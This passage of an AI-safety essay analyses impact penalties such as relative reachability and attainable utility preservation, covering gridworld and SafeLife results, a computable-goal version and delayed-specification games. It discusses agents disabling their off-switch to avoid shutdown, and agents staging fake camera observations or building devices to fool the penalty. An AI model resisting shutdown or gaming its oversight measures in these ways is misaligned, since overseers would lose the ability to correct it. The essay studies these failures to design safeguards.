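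$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. A state has reachability 1 if the agent is already there, a little less if it is a few steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the agent's current state $c$ with a baseline state $b$. It is the average loss of reachability over all $n$ states $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and any gain counts as zero:

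$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(b;z_i) - R(c;z_i)\big).$$

Relative reachability averages over all states, so its penalty grows with the damage. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. It also fails to distinguish pushing the crate aside from pushing it into a corner. An agent that pushes the crate aside and then back ends up on the crate's other side, so both routes count as fully irreversible. Relative reachability distinguishes them because a crate in a corner rules out many more states.

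AUP gives much the same measure if its auxiliary set contains one reward function per state, each giving a reward of 1 for being in that state. This set contains no more information about the designers' wishes than random goals do, but it covers every state systematically, while random goals are only a sample.

Relative reachability's two failures in the table come from design choices other than sampling, so they don't show that sampling works better. It fails Offset by putting the vase back, but Turner and colleagues tested it with a baseline in which the agent had never acted, and AUP does the same with that baseline. In Correction, relative reachability and the decreases-only version of AUP both fail because neither penalizes an agent for avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tasks if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value. Experiments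 by Krakovna and colleagues support this, since both measures avoided the bad incentives tested when they used a baseline that compares each action with idling at that step.

The gridworlds are good evidence about baselines and signs, but weak evidence that random goals are better than full coverage. Random goals do have a clear computational advantage. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, or 1,600 values for a board with 40 states, while AUP requires one Q-function for each auxiliary goal.

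### The off-switch and delayed effects

Model-free AUP failed Correction because the one-step comparison hardly penalizes disabling the switch when the agent could still do so on its next move. In Turner and colleagues' example, an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the penalty is 1. At γ = 0.996, a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. Once the penalty of 1 is divided by the scale term of 249 and multiplied by λ = 0.67, disabling the switch lowers the agent's reward by less than 0.003.

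The agent incurs a large penalty of λ for reaching the goal, because doing so ends the episode and reduces all the auxiliary Q-values to zero. With λ = 0.67, it still keeps 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and disabling the switch remains worthwhile as long as λ is below 1. This matches the experiments, in which Model-free AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at that level it also never reached the goal in the other tasks.

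Longer rollouts fix this. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's 2020 essay on the experiments, describes a version that compares disabling the switch and then waiting four steps with waiting five steps. This comparison includes the shutdown, so if the scale term stays the same, the agent is penalized about λ for disabling the switch and another λ for reaching the goal. It would end up with roughly 1 − 2λ, or −0.34 at λ = 0.67, so it does better to let itself shut down. By this rough count, the fix also depends on the weight, because the agent would disable the switch again if λ were below about 0.5.

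A comparison at one fixed step also misses anything that happens later. If the vase breaks at step fifteen, a nine-step rollout ends before the damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares the two branches at every future step, giving later steps less weight. This catches effects after any delay, provided the agent's model can predict what happens while it idles.

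Rollouts have their own drawback, which Turner and Daniel Filan discussed in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast. An agent has to leave a house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for opening the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. It is penalized again for closing the door, because that saves a vase that would now break if the agent did nothing. The agent therefore gets two penalties for a harmless plan, and since closing the door doesn't help with the task, it has a reason to leave the door open. A hedge between readings would have the same problem with any plan that briefly puts one reading at risk and then makes it safe again.

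### Why five random goals were enough

Turner and colleagues varied the number of random goals and found that five were enough. They inferred that the optimal values of different goals are correlated. If those values were mostly unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't cause side effects". In the AXRP interview, Turner said that there was no formal explanation when the paper came out, only intuitions. For instance, an agent that dies can't achieve any goal, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve most goals better.

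A simplified calculation shows that a handful of random goals is enough to detect damage that removes a large share of the agent's options. Suppose an agent can reach $N$ states, can stay in any of them, and discounts the future so little that time spent travelling barely reduces its return. For a random goal, it should go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. If an action cuts off half of the states, the best state for a given random goal has a one in two chance of being among them, so a penalty based on one goal misses the damage half the time. If the penalty uses five random goals, all of them miss the damage only once in 32 times.

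The penalty is still small, because the next-best state is usually nearly as good. The expected highest of $N$ uniform draws is $N/(N+1)$, so going from 40 states to 20 lowers it from 0.976 to 0.952, or by about 2.4 per cent. At λ = 0.67, the resulting penalty is about 0.016. That can be enough to change the agent's behaviour in a task like Options, where each extra step on the longer path reduces the reward by only 0.4 per cent. If the detour had reduced the reward by a tenth, a penalty of this size would not have made the agent take it. The gridworlds thus resemble the ship example with a dry shed, because the agent can avoid the damage while losing little reward.

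Random goals protect a reading much less well when it depends on one particular state. If an action cuts off the only one of 40 states that satisfies the correct reading, that reading loses all its attainable utility, while a random goal loses about 0.06 per cent on average. Drawing thousands of random goals makes this estimate steadier but no larger. If the correct reading were one of two in the auxiliary set, with equal attainable utilities, its loss would give a scaled penalty of 0.5, about 800 times as much. The auxiliary set therefore needs good readings when the correct reading is narrow, though it can do without them when the danger is broad damage.

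The appendix to the SafeLife study includes a theorem that does protect narrow readings, though only from certain actions. If the agent can be sure of getting from one state to another and back, taking at most $k$ steps each way, then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.996 and $k$ = 2, this is about 2, out of a possible 250. An action that the agent can quickly undo can do little harm to any reading, listed or unlisted, that can be written as a reward function over the model's states. For actions that the agent can't undo, the harm depends on whether the readings are correlated.

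Two readings can be uncorrelated because they concern separate parts of the world. M and F, the readings of "preserve the ship" as timber and as working vessel, don't depend on the silt around the hull, so a penalty built from them doesn't measure changes to the silt. Random goals over complete states would measure those changes, because they give a different reward to every arrangement of silt that the model distinguishes. A designer might therefore want to include random goals in the set along with both readings. Suppose the museum adds five random goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 after waiting, and either repair disturbs the site enough to lower each of these utilities by 1. The scale term rises to 70, and the penalties are 15/70 for burning the old planks and 6/70 for storing them. At λ = 1, burning scores 0.79 and storing 0.71. The random goals add a penalty for damaging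 the site, but it is too small to stop the repair. They also reduce M's weight so much that the robot now burns the planks.

Two readings of a goal are opposed when an irreversible choice helps one at the expense of the other. Their reward functions don't have to be opposites, and opposite reward functions aren't enough to make them opposed. An agent that can move freely between the best and worst states for a goal can serve both that goal and its negation, and it loses some of its ability to serve either if it gets stuck in the middle. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, found that AUP agents largely kept their ability to pursue both an intended goal and its negation. But suppose a ship is about to slide down a slipway into the sea, and the robot has one chance to secure it permanently on land. One reading wants the ship afloat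 and the other wants it dry. Idling leaves the first with an attainable utility of 10 and the second with 0, while securing the ship reverses these values. The penalty for securing it is 20 and the scale term is 10, so AUP subtracts 2λ from the reward for securing the ship and nothing from the reward for idling. AUP therefore favours whichever reading idling happens to serve, however unlikely that reading is.

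The gridworlds contain few such cases. Correction has only about 19 states, and each board has one side effect, which happens immediately and close to the agent. Even in Damage, AUP discourages harming the person only because their presence is part of the state, so removing them changes what the agent can bring about. If an injury left no trace in the state, AUP would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

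### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The SafeLife agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. In some levels it earns reward for building patterns in marked areas, and in others for removing red cells. It then leaves through an exit.

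The levels also contain green patterns that have no effect on the reward. These are often fragile, and one change can spread through them in ways that are hard to reverse. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells' positions at the end of an episode differ from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Zero is a perfect score, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. Wainwright and Eckersley rule out penalizing changes to green cells specifically during training, because an agent trained that way would score well without having learned to avoid side effects in general.

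Assigning a random reward to each state won't work in SafeLife, which has billions of states, too many for any agent to learn which one has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and collect pictures of the game. They used these to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each picture and a decoder learns to rebuild it. In the default setting, the encoder compressed the whole picture to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.

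A separate network then learned Q-values for this reward over a million steps. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the primary reward minus the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. A high λ from the start could have taught the agent to stand still before it learned the task. The penalty had no scale term here, so these values of λ depend on the encoder's units and aren't comparable with the 0.67 used in the gridworlds.

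Turner and colleagues compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used standard learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN). The third, a "naive" agent, was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state. The fourth used AUP with a random projection, which turned a shrunken picture into a number with random weights instead of a trained encoder. All the agents except DQN learned with PPO, so PPO without a penalty is the natural benchmark. The four tasks had static or randomly changing levels, and most results average five training runs on each of four sets of eight levels.

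| Task | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy (append-still-easy) | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells (append-still) | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, random growth (append-spawn) | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | about the same | about 75% |

AUP did worst on side effects when removing red cells, where it avoided only a quarter of the damage PPO caused. It did worst on reward in the building task with more green cells, where both PPO and DQN earned more. In those two tasks, the naive agent caused fewer side effects than AUP but also earned less reward. The naive agent did well on side effects because static levels change little unless the agent changes them, so comparing the board with its starting state is close to measuring side effects directly. In the task with random growth, that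 comparison also counted changes the agent didn't cause, and the naive agent usually earned no reward.

These percentages depend heavily on which levels the agents trained on. In the main comparison, AUP caused 28 per cent as many side effects as PPO on the easy building task, but in a further set of runs with the same settings, it caused just over half as many. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. With more training levels, side effects tended to increase, although even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO.

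### How much a single learned goal explains

Turner had thought that larger worlds might need many more random goals. If AUP worked by sampling the states an agent can still reach, a game with billions of states should need a very large sample. *Attainable Utility Preservation* treats the success of one goal as strong evidence that AUP isn't really about reachability. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of many goals, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage.

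The SafeLife and gridworld goals aren't fully comparable, though. A random goal in a gridworld can give very different rewards to two neighbouring states. The SafeLife goal came from an encoder trained to capture what varies across pictures, so it tends to give similar pictures similar rewards. One such goal may cover a large world better than one random goal covers a small one.

Some of the results also don't fit the correlation argument very well. Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but using four or eight goals in SafeLife gave poor results, which surprised Turner and colleagues. If the values of all goals were correlated and the agent knew them accurately, extra goals should do no harm. A plausible reason for the poor results is that the agent's estimates are inaccurate. Turner and colleagues found that goals were harder to learn when their encodings had more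 dimensions. An error in a Q-value can make two equally harmless actions look different. Because the penalty takes absolute values, such errors don't cancel out across goals, and they penalize the agent for doing anything.

AUP's higher reward in two of the tasks is also puzzling, since a penalty for side effects shouldn't help an agent build patterns. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be shaping the reward, incidentally guiding the agent towards good behaviour during training. If so, part of the drop in side effects could come from easier learning rather than preserved options. The random projection might have helped settle this. It did little on three tasks but cut side effects by 48 per cent in the one with random growth. However, the paper lists a λ of only 0.001 for it, so its weak results could reflect a weak penalty.

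### What the learned goal leaves out

The SafeLife goal comes from the agent's own learned representation, so it can't reflect anything that representation omits. Before training the encoder, the experimenters shrank the pictures by averaging neighbouring pixels and converted them to greyscale. The side-effect score, however, depends on which cells are green. A red cell and a green cell of equal brightness would give the encoder the same input, so swapping one for the other would leave the auxiliary reward unchanged. The encoder also reduces each picture to a single number, which must leave out most of the remaining detail. Nobody has worked out what information that number retains, and Turner and colleagues called for research on interpreting the auxiliary Q-values.

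AUP still reduced side effects, probably because damage in SafeLife tends to spread until it changes the brightness of whole regions. Rival readings of a goal might differ in something much subtler. For example, a cleaning task could mean "remove the red cells" or "remove the cells that aren't green", and these require the same actions until a third colour appears. An agent whose auxiliary goal ignores colour has no particular reason to stay able to serve both readings.

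Filan raised the general form of this problem on AXRP. People who care about the temperature and pressure of a gas would want side effects described in those terms, not by the position of every molecule. Turner replied that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the primary reward, which might describe the world as a set of objects. Designers would then need to supply the right kind of variables, but not the right goal. This makes their task easier when everyone agrees on the variables. It helps much less after an ontological crisis, when the agent has replaced its old variables and its designers no longer know which of the new ones their goal refers to.

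AUP can also miss distant damage. In a 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner expected AUP to handle much of the side-effect problem for agents that are less capable than people and physically interact with nearby objects. Effects on the other side of the world may not show up in the agent's auxiliary values. A reading about distant events could therefore be correctly specified in the auxiliary set and still get little protection, because the learned Q-values would hardly change when the agent made that reading harder to satisfy.

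### Tests since 2020

Neither study used rival readings of one goal, and no later experiment appears to have done so. The 2022 follow-up used random auxiliary goals again. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also leaves the choice of goals open, since its proofs require only that the auxiliary utilities be diverse. A direct test would give an agent a few defensible readings as its auxiliary set, reveal the intended one after it had acted, and compare its result with an agent's result when protecting the same number of random goals.

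The nearest later experiment is in an appendix to Overman and Bayati (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses an AUP-like penalty whose weight rises after each harmful outcome and falls after harmless ones. The appendix compares this penalty with ordinary fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where an agent crosses a board inhabited by eight species, with one auxiliary goal for avoiding harm to each. These goals were meaningful and written by hand, unlike those of 2020, but they were eight separate concerns that all mattered at once, and no later step revealed one of them to be the true goal.

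Fixed-weight AUP did badly when conditions changed. In one 70-step run in summer, when animals were plentiful, it caused 88 units of harm, compared with 61 for the adjustable version, and spent longer standing still. In a winter run it caused less harm than the adjustable version, 19 units compared with 55, but it waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 squares, compared with 36. So even with well-chosen auxiliary goals, a single λ can be too lax in one season and too strict in the next. An agent hedging between rival readings of a goal couldn't easily use an adjustable weight, because someone has to report after each step whether the agent did harm, and people may not know that until they have settled which reading they meant.

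## Using every computable goal, to avoid choosing an ontology

The SafeLife encoder never received the cells' colours, and a hand-written list of readings leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. In both cases someone chose a vocabulary for the auxiliary goals, and the penalty misses anything the vocabulary can't express. Turner designed the first published version of AUP, in the 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, to avoid that choice by including every goal that a computer program could express in the auxiliary set.

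Using every computable goal seems to avoid two problems for a hedge between readings. De Blanc's agent had to translate its goal because the goal was defined in terms of atoms and the new world-model had none, but an agent whose set already contains every computable goal has no list to translate. The set would also seem to include any reading its designers forgot, such as the archaeologist's reading of a museum's goal to "preserve the ship".

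### The requirement behind the proposal

*Impact Measure Desiderata*, an earlier list on Turner's website, TurnTrout, sets out requirements for impact measures, which are penalties that limit how much an agent changes the world. One requirement is that a measure be "representation-agnostic", meaning that an agent should calculate roughly the same impact if it represented its perceptions differently but did the same things, with the same effects. A measure that counts changed objects fails this test. Replacing forty planks in a ship changes forty objects in one world-model, one in a model that recognises only ships, and perhaps none in a model that treats the repaired ship as the same ship.

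The measure must also be value-agnostic, meaning that an agent can calculate it without knowing much about what people want. Designers add an impact measure in case they fail to teach the agent human values. If the penalty relied on the same learned values, it would probably fail at the same time. And if designers could write a penalty that reliably applied only to bad changes, they would have little need for an impact measure, because an agent that minimised that penalty would already be serving human values.

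Turner no longer endorses grading impact measures against this list of requirements, but still distrusts definitions based on a world-model's contents. A later essay on TurnTrout cites ontological crises as evidence against such definitions. Using a list of readings deliberately breaks the value-agnostic requirement, since the list records what people might have meant.

### Goals over actions and observations

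The 2018 version scores the agent's own experience, which avoids having to describe the world. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image. A utility function $u$ gives any stretch of this history a number between 0 and 1. The set $U$ contains every such function that a program could calculate and that scores an empty record 0. A deactivated agent receives only empty records, so it can't achieve any utility.

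Attainable utility is again the best expected score after action $a_t$, now looking $m$ steps ahead:

$$Q_u(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+m}}\big[u(h_{t:t+m})\big].$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $h_{t:t+m}$ is the stretch of history that $u$ scores. The agent needs a model that predicts its next observation, but the model doesn't have to divide the world into any particular objects.

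The penalty is a weighted sum over the whole set:

$$\text{PENALTY}(h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{u \in U} w_u \,\big| Q_u(h_{<t}a_t) - Q_u(h_{<t}\varnothing) \big|.$$

The set is infinite, so the functions can't all have the same weight. The natural choice is $w_u = 2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $u$, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer could evaluate the full sum, and Turner offers it as an ideal to approximate.

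The agent also compares attainable utilities after its plan has finished, and uses the larger of the immediate and delayed changes as the penalty. It then divides this penalty by $N$ times the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, where $N$ is a budget. Since the primary goal is worth at most 1, a plan whose scaled penalties add up to more than 1 is worse than idling. The agent therefore never chooses a plan it expects to have more impact than making $N$ paperclips.

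Turner illustrates the calculation with small sets of utility functions. In one example, four equally weighted functions respectively reward a painted square, an unpainted square, being in a closet and being outside it. Spilling the paint makes the unpainted square unattainable and doesn't affect the other three functions, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet, which has a one-way door, rules out both painting the square and being outside, so the penalty is 1/2. With $N = 1$ and a reference penalty of 0.5, the scaled penalties are 0.5 and 1. If the agent's goal is the painted square, it spills the paint, for a net score of 0.5, and stays out of the closet.

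Both penalties in that example are for opportunity costs, because each action uses up something that another goal needed. In a second example, the penalty is for a gain in general ability. The agent expects a 95 per cent chance that people will switch it off. Disabling the switch would let it reach any of three squares, each rewarded by one auxiliary function. Every attainable utility would rise by 0.95, making the scaled penalty 1.9. That is more than any goal is worth, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

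### What the theorem proves

Turner argues that a useful action always involves one of these two kinds of change. The formal support is a theorem called "no free attainable utility". Let $u_A$ be the agent's own goal. If

$$Q_{u_A}(h_{<t}a) \neq Q_{u_A}(h_{<t}\varnothing),$$

then $U$ contains some other function $u$ for which

$$Q_u(h_{<t}a) \neq Q_u(h_{<t}\varnothing).$$

An agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. Turner proves this by showing that an action that helps $u_A$ must raise the probability of some observation that $u_A$ scores highly. Any other function that scores this observation highly also gains, and the set of all computable functions must contain at least one such function. The same reasoning applies to losses.

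The argument has a gap, because the action may also make a different high-scoring observation less likely, and the second function could lose as much as it gains. A shorter proof avoids this by using $u = u_A/2$, which is computable and belongs to $U$. Its attainable utility is always half that of $u_A$, so the two change together. The theorem is therefore true, but it shows very little, since the other goal may be just a scaled-down copy of the agent's own.

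It can also fail for a smaller set, even an infinite one. Suppose the auxiliary set contains every weighted blend of the timber reading M and the working-vessel reading F, and a fire has destroyed the ship beyond repair. Every blend scores 0 whatever the robot does. If its new task is to clear the site, the penalty is zero whether it sifts the ash by hand or bulldozes everything.

With all computable functions included, the theorem has the opposite weakness. Histories record actions, so $U$ contains a function that scores 1 if the agent raises its arm now and 0 if it doesn't. Raising an arm in an empty room changes that attainable utility and incurs some penalty. So does every other action except idling, even one that accomplishes nothing, which makes the theorem close to trivial for functions over full histories. Turner expects the reference action to cancel this penalty, because making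 a paperclip also differs from idling. That may well work, but it depends on the size of each penalty, and the theorem only addresses whether a penalty exists.

### How much weight a reading gets

A reading whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. A thousand bits is 125 characters of text, which is very short for a program that recognises a ship's original timbers in camera images. Most of the weight goes to much simpler functions, such as the brightness of one pixel.

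Burning the old planks would change how well the robot could achieve some of those simple functions, but no more than burning any other wood would. Suppose the museum's yard holds a stack of timbers from the ship and a stack of scrap, and the two look the same to the robot. Nearly all the weight is on functions that treat the stacks alike, so burning either has almost the same penalty. A budget small enough to protect the relics therefore also keeps the robot from clearing away the scrap, and a larger one lets it burn both.

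Better sensors could make this worse. If the robot could detect air currents and drifting dust, many functions of its observations would depend on how the dust was arranged, and a value-agnostic set can't exclude those functions on the grounds that people don't care about dust. Almost any action also alters the air, then the weather, and eventually which people meet and have children, so a penalty on differences between outcomes would nearly always be enormous. AUP partly avoids this problem because it compares what the agent can still achieve, which can be the same in two outcomes even if every speck of dust is in a different place, since the agent may be equally able to rearrange the dust in both.

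The set $U$ provides part of the promised independence from representation. If someone re-encodes every observation with a reversible program, $U$ stays the same, because applying a computable function to re-encoded data is itself a computable function. A random sample of goals over states doesn't have this property. If designers split the category "plank" into "oak plank" and "pine plank" and then draw their random goals over the finer states, irreversibly replacing oak with pine changes attainable utilities, though it didn't before. The designers can safely ignore the type of wood only if they know that the true goal doesn't depend on it.

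The weights, however, depend on the programming language. Switching languages can change the length of a function's shortest program by up to some constant $c$, the length of a translator between them, and so change the function's weight by a factor of up to $2^c$. With $c = 100$, that factor is about $10^{30}$. In a language with a built-in command for "original timber", M would have a short program and a large weight. Designers who include every goal still have to choose which goals their language can express briefly, and that choice is much like choosing an ontology.

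### Facts the agent never observes

Some readings concern things that no sensor detects. The archaeologist wants the silt under the hull left intact, but the robot's camera can't see it. A function over observations can reward images of an undisturbed surface, or it can calculate how likely the silt is to be intact given everything the robot has seen. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines the second approach.

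The transformation preserves expected utility but not regret, which compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. After the transformation, the reference agent can predict observations as if it knew the environment but must calculate reward as if it didn't. Low regret on the transformed reading is therefore weak evidence about the silt in the actual museum. The transformation also makes the reward function more complex, so it gets less weight in Turner's weighted set. A function that infers the state of the silt from images also needs a model of how the two are related, so it has an ontology built in.

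Even when the camera sees the relevant object, the right appearance may be enough to score well. Suppose a function rewards images of the old timbers. If the robot burns the timbers, it could still score almost as well later by putting a good photograph in front of its camera, so the penalty for the fire is small. The robot doesn't have to print the photograph, since attainable utility depends on what it could do. A function that scored the whole history could give a lower score for the burning, but the delayed comparison in the 2018 version scores only what happens after the plan, to separate attainable utility from what the agent did before.

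Turner knew of a related trick, in which the agent builds a device that detects which function the agent is maximising and displays suitable observations. All the attainable utilities then stay level while the agent pursues its primary goal without restraint. The proposed fix is to prohibitively penalise any action that doesn't make the primary goal more attainable than idling would. This would rule out building the device, which doesn't advance the goal by itself, but it wouldn't stop the robot from burning planks when that is the quickest way to finish the repair.

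### Power as a common currency

Turner concedes in the essay that most of the weight is probably not on the complicated functions that matter to people, but suggests that the content of the set may hardly matter, because power helps an agent achieve utility under almost any function that rewards effort. Constant functions add nothing to the penalty, and attainable utility for most of the others should rise and fall with the agent's power. On this account, the ability to stage observations is useful, because an agent with more resources can stage more of them, which raises attainable utility even for functions that mean nothing to anyone.

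If this is right, a very small set of goals would be enough. It could be just the agent's own goal, or a single function that equals 1 as long as nobody has deactivated the agent. The theory also fits the later experiments, in which using five random goals or one learned goal prevented a good deal of damage.

But the single survival function gives the ship robot no reason to spare the timbers. Burning them, storing them and waiting all leave the robot running, so each has zero penalty, and the robot burns them because that earns the most primary reward. The same function heavily penalizes disabling the off-switch, so the museum can still stop the robot and tell it that "the ship" meant the timbers, but the robot may already have burned them.

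Turner has an argument that could close this gap. If people commit to switching the agent off only when they see it behave badly, any action they dislike changes its chance of staying on, and so changes every attainable utility. Suppose that burning the planks raises the chance of a shutdown from zero to 30 per cent. If attainable utilities are near 1, each falls by about 0.3, and dividing by the reference penalty of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of about 0.6. Burning then scores about 0.4 and storing 0.8, so the robot stores the planks even though nobody has listed M.

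This works only if the museum staff notice the fire and object. Turner expects an agent under this incentive to still do small harms when it is practically sure nobody will find out. If the order's meaning is still unsettled, the staff might also watch the planks burn without objecting and learn only later that the order meant the wood. The more the penalty relies on approval, the less value-agnostic it becomes, because the values then come from people's reactions.

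### Choosing goals that people care about

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan asked Krakovna whether side effects could be defined without reference to what humans want. One of Filan's examples was an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. Krakovna thought a useful value-agnostic measure was probably impossible, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. The two stacks of wood illustrate why, since a penalty that treats relics and scrap alike has to be too strict about the scrap or too lax about the relics.

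Even if this is so, designers could fill the auxiliary set with a broad sample of things people care about, rather than teach the agent all human values first, and rely on correlations to protect the rest. Turner suggests something similar for near-term agents. In the 2018 essay, he conjectures that a robot crossing a factory floor would move fairly carefully if its set contained functions loosely related to cleaning and stacking pallets. An agent could infer part of the sample from its surroundings, because people have already arranged them. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

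Turner's worry about shared failure still applies, since designers who misunderstand what people want may choose a bad sample of goals. But even a quite rough sample can be useful, as long as it includes a goal that becomes harder to achieve when the agent does damage. An agent that maximises learned values, by contrast, needs those values to be right in detail.

Designers could also combine a broad set with a short list of readings, as long as they fix the readings' share of the total weight. Suppose M and F together have a share $s$ of the penalty, each normalised by its own attainable utility after waiting, and the rest of the set measures only power. Burning then has a penalty of $0.5s$ and storing $0.05s$, so the robot stores the planks if λ is above about $0.44/s$. If the readings have half the weight, λ must be above about 0.89. If they have only the $2^{-1000}$ that a reading might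 get in the all-inclusive set, λ must be above $10^{300}$, and the penalty for even the slightest change in the robot's power would then stop all work.

So someone has to set the readings' share by hand. The broad part of the set penalizes the robot for acquiring resources or making itself harder to switch off, whichever reading is right. The short list is better at protecting particular things, such as the old timbers, whose loss would barely affect the robot's power.

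## Readings as a prior: games in which the true goal is revealed later

A designer who mixes readings with a broad set of goals has to choose the readings' share by hand, because AUP has no rule for weighting auxiliary goals. Designers can instead base the weights on probabilities if they can estimate how likely each reading is and roughly when they will know which one they meant. They can then calculate what an agent should do in the meantime. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner et al., 2022) models this situation as a "delayed specification" game, which is the closest thing to a formal theory of the hedge.

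### The rules of the game

The game is a kind of assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistance game as a two-player game in which an assistant and a user share a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first. In most assistance games, the assistant learns about the reward by watching the user. In the delayed version, it learns nothing about the reward until a random time $t$, when the user announces the whole reward function. This time doesn't depend on the assistant's actions. Before $t$, the assistant has only a probability distribution $D$ over the possible reward functions.

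Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to an Uber driver with no passenger, who doesn't know the next destination but can wait somewhere convenient for many likely ones. In a hedge, $D$ is the designers' credence over the readings. The ship robot might give a probability of 0.5 each to M, on which the ship is its original timbers, and F, on which it is a working vessel.

Once the user announces the goal, the assistant should pursue it as well as it can, because under the rules the user announces only the true reward function and the assistant's score depends on that function. The open problem is what to do before the announcement. The paper calls the assistant's behaviour in that period its prefix policy.

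### Reward before the answer and ability after it

Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward of state $s$ over all the functions in $D$, and let $\bar V^*(s)$ be the average of their optimal values from $s$. The expected score of a prefix policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^t\, \bar V^*(s_t)\Big].$$

The sum is what the agent earns before the announcement. It can't yet adapt its behaviour to the true goal, so in expectation it earns the average reward. The last term is what it earns afterwards, when it knows the goal and can optimise for it. The order of averaging and optimising matters. Suppose a robot could earn 10 under M or 10 under F, but not both. If it has to commit before the announcement, it earns 5 on average. If it can wait, it earns 10 whichever reading is true.

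The paper's Theorem 2.7 states this result in terms of POWER, a measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, introduced to correct two defects in $\bar V^*$. The average optimal value includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER subtracts the current reward and rescales the rest:

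$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

If $D$ draws each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which it can choose between two states, and stay in either, has a POWER of 2/3, the expected higher value of two random draws. In these terms, the normalised score of a prefix policy is

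$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_D(s_t,\gamma)\big].$$

POWER depends on $D$, so despite its name it needn't have much to do with resources or influence. If $D$ contains only the goal of being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. If M and F are the only goals in $D$, POWER measures how well the robot could serve those two readings.

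### Where the penalty weight comes from

If designers know only how long they expect to take on average, Turner and colleagues recommend assuming a constant probability $p$ of an announcement at each step, with $p$ equal to one divided by the average wait. This assumes as little as possible beyond the average. It also means that the best action depends only on the current state and not on how long the agent has already waited. By Theorem 2.9, the best prefix policy is then the ordinary optimal policy for the reward function

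$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V^*(s),$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The discount factor is lower than γ because an announcement may end the period of ignorance at any step. At γ = 0.996, it is about 0.90 for $p$ = 0.1 and 0.50 for $p$ = 0.5.

Revealing the true goal later makes the problem much easier to solve. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), choosing the best action for a user with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, a very hard class of problem, even when the world contains no randomness. In the delayed game with two readings, the agent has to solve only three ordinary decision problems, one for each reading and one for $R'$.

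Turner and colleagues then rewrite $R'$ so that it looks like AUP. They subtract the average optimal value the agent would have had at the same step under some default policy, such as idling from the start, and divide by $1-p$. In their Proposition 3.3, the agent maximises

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - V^*_R(s_i)\Big],$$

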